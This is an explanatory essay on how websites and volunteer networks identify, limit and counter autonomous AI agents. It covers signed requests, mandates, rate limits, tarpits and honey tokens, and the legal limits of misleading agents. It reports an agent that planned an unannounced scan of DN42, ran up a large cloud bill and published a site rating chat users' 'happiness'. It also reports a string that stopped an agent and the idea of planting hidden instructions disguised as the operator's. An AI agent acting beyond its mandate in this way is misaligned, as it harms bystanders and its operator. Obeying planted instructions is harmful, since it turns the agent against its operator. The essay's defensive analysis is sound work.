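A website normally recognises a bot by its internet address or by the name it gives for its software. Anyone can copy the name, and customers of a cloud company share its addresses. Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), replaces these clues with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the method:

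1. The company or person behind the agent creates a pair of keys. They keep the private key secret and publish the public key at a web address they control.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is contacting, the time, an expiry time and the web address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
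4. The site checks the signature against the key. If they match, it can log, slow down or block everything signed under that web address.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether the agent is harmless or has permission. A blocked operator can start again with a new address. The draft is for honest senders who want sites to recognise them when they return.

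A signature that covers only the site's name also works for any page on that site until it expires, so anyone who copies one could pose as the agent. The draft recommends expiry within 24 hours and lets agents sign more of each request. It has no way to revoke a stolen key at once, so the owner can only remove the key from the published list and wait for each site to refresh its copy.

DN42's signed registry changes already offer something similar. Web Bot Auth would not have covered the May agent's scan, because port scans are not web requests. It also would not have helped matplotlib much, because MJ Rathbun worked through GitHub, and any signature would have reached GitHub's servers rather than the volunteers reading the pull request.

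### Naming the agent and the person behind it

A signature is more useful if the site can look up what the signer intends to do. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, proposes a small file that describes an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A maintainer could compare the stated rate with the traffic. However, the agent's owner writes the file, so it doesn't prove that the agent will behave as described.

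One company's agent may also serve millions of people, in which case the site sees only the company. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, has an interest in solving it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled code that a computer calculates from other data, so a site could block one troublesome user without learning their name or shutting out everyone else. That would suit Wikipedia, which blocks pseudonymous accounts every day. Anyone who wanted to sue the user would still have to get the name from the company.

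Delegated credentials also connect the agent to whoever gave it permission. *Intégrer une identité vérifiable à un agent Claude Code* (kaizencode, 2026) shows how a hobbyist can create one. The person publishes an identifier under their own domain name and keeps its key on their computer. The agent gets a separate identifier and key. The person then signs a mandate that links the two identifiers.

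Suppose Iris, the invented student, signs a mandate that lets her agent update her DN42 registry entries until 31 December. A maintainer can check her signature, the agent's signature and the expiry date. If the agent then offers to maintain a piece of DN42's software, the maintainer can see that the mandate does not cover the offer. The mandate would also help Iris if the agent started an unannounced scan, because it is evidence that she had asked only for registry updates.

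| Method | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | A keyholder for a certain web address sent it | Who runs the agent, or that it is harmless |
| Agent card | What the agent's owner has stated about it | That the statements are true |
| Hashed user ID | Which requests came from the same account | The user's name |
| Signed mandate | The holder of a certain key gave this permission | That the holder is who they say, or that the agent will obey |

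None of these solves Fedora's problem, because a thief who takes over the computer where a contributor keeps the key can sign a valid mandate. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, want systems to record where an agent's authority came from, how far it extended and the circumstances in which the agent acted. They also want permission to be revocable and to depend on how the agent behaves. Under those rules, an account that began changing bug priorities without explanation in April might have lost that permission before May.

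### Who uses these schemes?

Signing has spread among large companies. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI, which signs ChatGPT Agent's requests, Amazon, whose service for running agents signs by default, and the infrastructure companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which check signatures. The directory still describes the method as niche on the open web. CHEQ, a security company, reports that Shopify adopted the method in May 2026 and Google in June. Google signs only some of its bots' traffic, according to NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*.

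The standard is behind schedule. *web-bot-auth*, a blog's guide to the protocol, says the IETF's working group had planned to submit finished specifications by the end of April 2026. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only in September, and the draft leaves delegation to a later document. Vouched, an identity company, says in its *Agentic Identity Webinar Series* (2026) that it has donated a delegation standard to an industry foundation. For now, a community that wants to see a mandate would have to choose a format and persuade operators to use it.

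A company can also sign one product's requests and leave those of its other products anonymous. ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests in 2025, but outside researchers had to work out that the agents on DseWiki belonged to OpenAI.

### Objections to identifying agents

Many volunteer projects let people take part under a nickname, and some of those people have good reasons to hide their identity. Requiring every agent to reveal its operator's legal name would expose operators to harassment, and the name might be false anyway. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track them, and suggest keys that stand for a role or an organisation. This protects privacy but leaves out the person's name, which a claimant needs most. A reasonable compromise is to accept an operator's long-standing pseudonym and ask for a legal name only where an agent could do serious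 damage, such as in an installer.

Critics also fear that large companies will decide which agents may use the web. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare added signatures to its programme for approved bots, began blocking AI crawlers by default and started testing a system for charging them. "Identity became provable and permission became sellable on the same day," writes Crawlbase, which sells crawling services and so has an interest in open access.

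However, their draft lets anyone with a web address publish a key without asking either company, and it says that a missing signature is not evidence against the sender. Sites can ignore that advice. In *Know Your Agent*, a guide for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends "No signature, no entry" for declared agents. On a volunteer network, this rule would turn away honest beginners who have never heard of signing, but would let in agents that pass as people by imitating Chrome.

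Small sites would also have to do the checking. The sender chooses the web address where the site fetches the key, so a malicious sender could direct the site's server to an enormous file or to a private machine behind its firewall. Meunier and Major recommend that sites limit file size and waiting time and refuse private addresses. DN42 runs on private addresses, so a member who followed that advice would reject every key published inside the network. A site can leave the checks to Cloudflare or Akamai, but then it depends on the companies the critics worry about.

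Knowing who sent an agent does not settle whether to let it in, as Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity*. Loosemore's other advice may therefore be more useful to volunteers, because it works on agents that carry no identification. He suggests capping what an account can do, asking the person behind it to confirm anything unusual and making actions easy to undo. Fedora, for example, could have let the account reassign three bugs a day and asked for confirmation before the fourth. The request should go through a channel the agent cannot use, because an agent that reads its operator's email could confirm its own actions. A short phone call is therefore safer for powerful permissions.

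## What may volunteers do to an agent that will not stop?

Volunteers may refuse to serve an agent, usually without needing to know who operates it. They take a legal risk if they send it something intended to damage its operator's system or run up the operator's costs. DN42's participants tried to run up an operator's costs in May 2026, and it is unclear whether that was lawful.

### Responses in order of force

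The table starts with the mildest response.

| Response | Effect on the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Close its request | Ends one discussion | It can open another |
| Limit its rate | Slows it down | An agent with many addresses gets many allowances |
| Demand proof of work | Makes its computer solve a puzzle first | Slows down people with old phones too |
| Block its account or address | Shuts it out | Innocent people may share the address |
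| Complain to the host | May cost it its machine | The host may do nothing |
| Trap it in endless text | Wastes its time and tokens | The volunteer's server has to supply the text |
| Mislead it | Gives it pointless work | Legal risk and unpredictable results |

Maintainers can close a request most easily when a rule already covers it. Libera.Chat, a volunteer-run chat network, bans agent software that could "wander" and reaffirmed the ban at a meeting in July because of earlier trouble, according to its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). Wiggers reports that DN42's participants banned the May agent and adopted a rule that only real people can take part. The next maintainer can cite that rule instead of debating bandwidth.

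Rate limits work well against an agent with one address. If a wiki allows each address 60 requests a minute, an agent needs 700 addresses to send 700 requests a second, and anyone who rents household connections can get that many.

One site owner received traffic at about that rate for months from a crawler on AWS machines in Singapore. He complained several times, and AWS replied that it had contacted its customer and that the activity did "not require further action", according to Feedbagel's *Developer Battles AWS-Based Bot Sending 2 Billion Monthly Requests*. He solved the problem himself with a Cloudflare filter and a setting that closes the connection without sending a page. His complaints did at least reach the customer, which may be reason enough to complain to the host when an agent's operator cannot be found.

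### Puzzles and traps

Anubis is a free program that makes a visitor's browser do some work before it can open a page. Xe Iaso wrote it in January 2025 after a crawler overloaded Iaso's own code server. It works in four steps:

1. The server sends the browser a string of text.
2. The browser adds a number to the string and calculates a hash, which nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
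3. It tries new numbers until the hash starts with enough zeros.
4. The server checks the answer with a single calculation and gives the browser a pass that lasts for several days.

If the hash must start with four zeros and each digit has 16 possible values, the browser needs 16^4 = 65,536 attempts on average. A computer that makes a million attempts a second finishes in 0.07 seconds, and an old phone that makes 50,000 needs 1.3 seconds. At the computer's speed, an agent that fetches 40,000 pages and throws away its pass each time would spend about 44 minutes on the puzzles. The computing time may deter a company that crawls millions of sites, but it hardly affects a hobbyist's agent that visits one. An agent that controls an ordinary browser may not detect the puzzle, because the browser solves it.

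A tarpit is a website that generates nonsense pages, each with links to more nonsense. tl;dr sec's *Tarpit for AI Crawlers, Google's OSS SCA Tool, Backdooring Backdoors* describes one such tool as a way to "sinkhole and misinform" AI bots. A considerate owner disallows the tarpit in robots.txt, so that only crawlers that ignore the file enter it.

Tarpits can be expensive for the volunteer. Sending 10-kilobyte pages to a bot that makes 700 requests a second uses about 18 terabytes of bandwidth a month, so many tarpits answer very slowly. Tarpits work better on simple crawlers than on agents, which can read the text and leave. One DN42 member directed the May agent to a tarpit that imitated his blog, and the agent reported that the page "simply displays an enumeration of random words", according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network*.

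Some deception only detects intruders. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends honey tokens, which are fake credentials left where an attacker would look for real ones. A DN42 member could leave a false password in a file on a router. This would not affect honest visitors. Anyone who tried the password would have been looking for a way in, and the member would have a specific event to report to the operator or the host.

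None of the web defences would have stopped the May agent's planned port scan. A firewall can discard the probes, but they still use up the connection's bandwidth before they reach the firewall. Refusing the agent a routing session would have kept the probes out of DN42.

### How DN42's members misled the agent

Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" in the chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources once it had shown what he considered malicious intent. Model companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text. Some of the mischief came earlier, before the agent had filed its pull request. The chat log in *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* shows burble joking about labelling any such request "Consensus Needed" for fun.

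Members asked the agent to calculate how long it would take to scan DN42's whole IPv6 range and to build an opt-out service. They also tried to make it use up outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. The first two requests were partly jokes, but the calculation exposed a flaw in the plan, and DN42's own rules call for an opt-out. However, the agent followed the opt-out instructions literally, so it searched for people in the chat and published a public site that rated their "happiness".

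### How much of the bill did they cause?

The members' tricks probably caused only a small part of the $6,531.30 directly. The operator blamed repeated deployments. The agent repeatedly applied a template, a file that describes a set of cloud machines and services. Each time, AWS created another set, including load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines.

Logan Kelly, whose company sells controls for agents, cautions that this explanation comes from the operator and cannot be checked. It is somewhat more believable because the operator had asked DN42 for money and could have blamed the members instead.

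At an assumed $2.15 an hour each, the original five machines would have cost $258 for a full day. For machines alone to account for the whole amount, about 127 would have had to run all day, roughly 25 times the original number. AWS limits how much an account can run at once, so 127 would be surprising, and other services probably made up part of the cost.

Outgoing traffic could have added to the cloud bill. At an assumed 9 cents a gigabyte, a member who downloaded from the agent's machines at 100 megabits per second for 24 hours would have cost the operator about $97. It would have taken 67 such members to reach the full bill, and there is no sign of downloading on that scale. The long calculations mostly used tokens, which the model company normally bills separately from cloud machines.

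The members may have had a larger indirect effect. The bill averaged $272 an hour, so if their tasks kept the agent busy six hours longer than a plain refusal would have, those tasks could have added about $1,600 to it. The members may also have prompted some of the deployments, for instance if the agent applied its template again each time they asked for a change. Neither Wiggers nor Kelly reports what triggered the repeated deployments.

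### Where counter-measures become unlawful

Volunteers can safely refuse service to an agent because strangers have no general right to use a volunteer's machine. An earlier agreement can change this, as it does for Freifunk members who have promised to carry one another's traffic.

A volunteer who sends something harmful can commit the American offence of damage by transmission even without accessing the operator's machine. A clear example is a compression bomb, a file of perhaps 10 megabytes that expands to 10 gigabytes when opened and can crash the program that opens it. A volunteer who serves one to an agent in order to crash it intends the damage, and the agent's bad behaviour is not a defence. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given victims of intrusions a limited right to strike back, but neither passed.

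Running up a bill is harder to classify. A machine that still works normally is not damaged in the American Act's sense, however much it costs to run. But if the wasted tokens used up a spending limit and the agent stopped, a prosecutor could argue that the volunteers had made it unavailable, which counts as damage.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act raises a similar question about impairment. The *Lennon* decision could count against the volunteers, because one of the judges relied on the sender's purpose. An operator whose agent asks questions has consented to answers, but perhaps not to answers that people write only to disrupt the agent. Still, a few dozen chat messages are far fewer than Lennon's five million emails.

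England's Fraud Act 2006 may be a greater risk. A person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement, intending to make someone else lose money, even without gaining anything. The Act expressly covers statements made to a machine. Telling an agent that DN42 will admit it once it has sent everyone a terabyte of data could be a false statement, though asking it for a long calculation is not. The prosecution would have to prove dishonesty by the standards of ordinary decent people, and a jury might see the statement as only a joke played on a nuisance agent.

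The operator could also sue for deceit, the civil wrong of causing loss by a deliberate lie. It would have to prove that a lie, rather than the agent's own repeated deployments, caused a particular part of the bill. It is unsettled whether an agent's belief in a lie counts as its operator's belief.

The string that stopped TomWikiAssist did the operator almost no harm, yet it comes closer to the wording of the computer offences than DN42's tricks do, because its whole purpose was to stop a program from working. If the operator complained, the editor could answer that the string only set off a safety feature in Claude, and that the operator had sent the agent to read whatever people wrote on that page. That seems a good answer, but no court has considered it, and the editor could have avoided the question by blocking the account first.

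Volunteers can safely make an open request for the agent to stop. It is not safe for a volunteer to plant a hidden instruction, disguised as the operator's, that tells the agent to delete its files, because the volunteer would be using the agent to damage the operator's machine.

### Was it fair to the operator?

People who defend the volunteers point out that the operator sent an agent with a powerful AWS key to strangers and left it unsupervised. The agent's plan would have flooded the volunteers' connections, and the agent kept asking for more of their time although they owed it no help. On Hacker News, a commenter called TheDong had little sympathy for people who use agents to "bother humans and avoid learning". According to Wiggers, the operator concluded after the bill arrived that "next time a better agent is needed", which did not help their case.

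Another commenter, mik3y, wanted to dislike the operator but then imagined "some kid just getting into computers" and remembered making expensive mistakes too. Someone else asked how a teenager would have a credit card. Nobody on the thread knew the operator's age or experience, and neither did DN42's members when they decided to waste the money.

The volunteers might not even have been wasting the operator's money. If the agent was running on a stolen key, the key's owner would have been charged instead. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month until thieves took its access keys and spent $14,000 in one day, much of it on calls to Claude.

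It would have taken the members a minute to send the operator a warning through the agent, which had already relayed one question and returned with an answer. They could have written: "Your agent says it is running five large AWS machines. We have refused its request. Please check your bill and switch them off." The agent might not have passed this on. The members didn't know how large the bill was, but they knew it was growing because the agent repeatedly told them.

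Of the volunteers' actions, refusing the agent is the easiest to justify and keeping it busy is the hardest. Without a routing session the agent could not scan DN42, so wasting its money protected nobody's connection. If it had been flooding members' lines and its operator had ignored a warning, using up its budget might have been the only quick way to stop it. Even then, the volunteers should first have blocked its traffic and complained to AWS.

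### Does a trick reduce what the operator owes?

The operator still owes AWS whatever the contract requires, no matter who encouraged the spending. AWS reduced this bill, but nothing suggests it did so because of the volunteers.

A trick matters more if the volunteer later claims compensation. Suppose Maya, the invented DN42 member in Leeds, jokingly tells Iris's agent that her old router can handle any speed. The agent therefore removes its speed limit and breaks the router. An English court could reduce Maya's damages for her share of the blame. If it put that share at half, her best realistic award of £445 would fall to £222.50. If it decided that she had agreed to the risk, she would get nothing. Her joke might also protect Iris from prosecution, because Iris would not know that the scan was unauthorised if she believed Maya had permitted it.

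Maya's joke can defeat only her own claim. If the agent also breaks a neighbour's router and Iris was careless, the neighbour can still recover the full loss from Iris. Iris could then ask the court to make Maya pay part of it.

If Iris instead sued Maya for deceit over a cloud bill, Maya could not have the damages reduced by pointing out that Iris had set no spending limit, because under English law a victim's carelessness does not reduce damages for deceit. Maya could still argue that Iris would have run up the same bill without the deceit.
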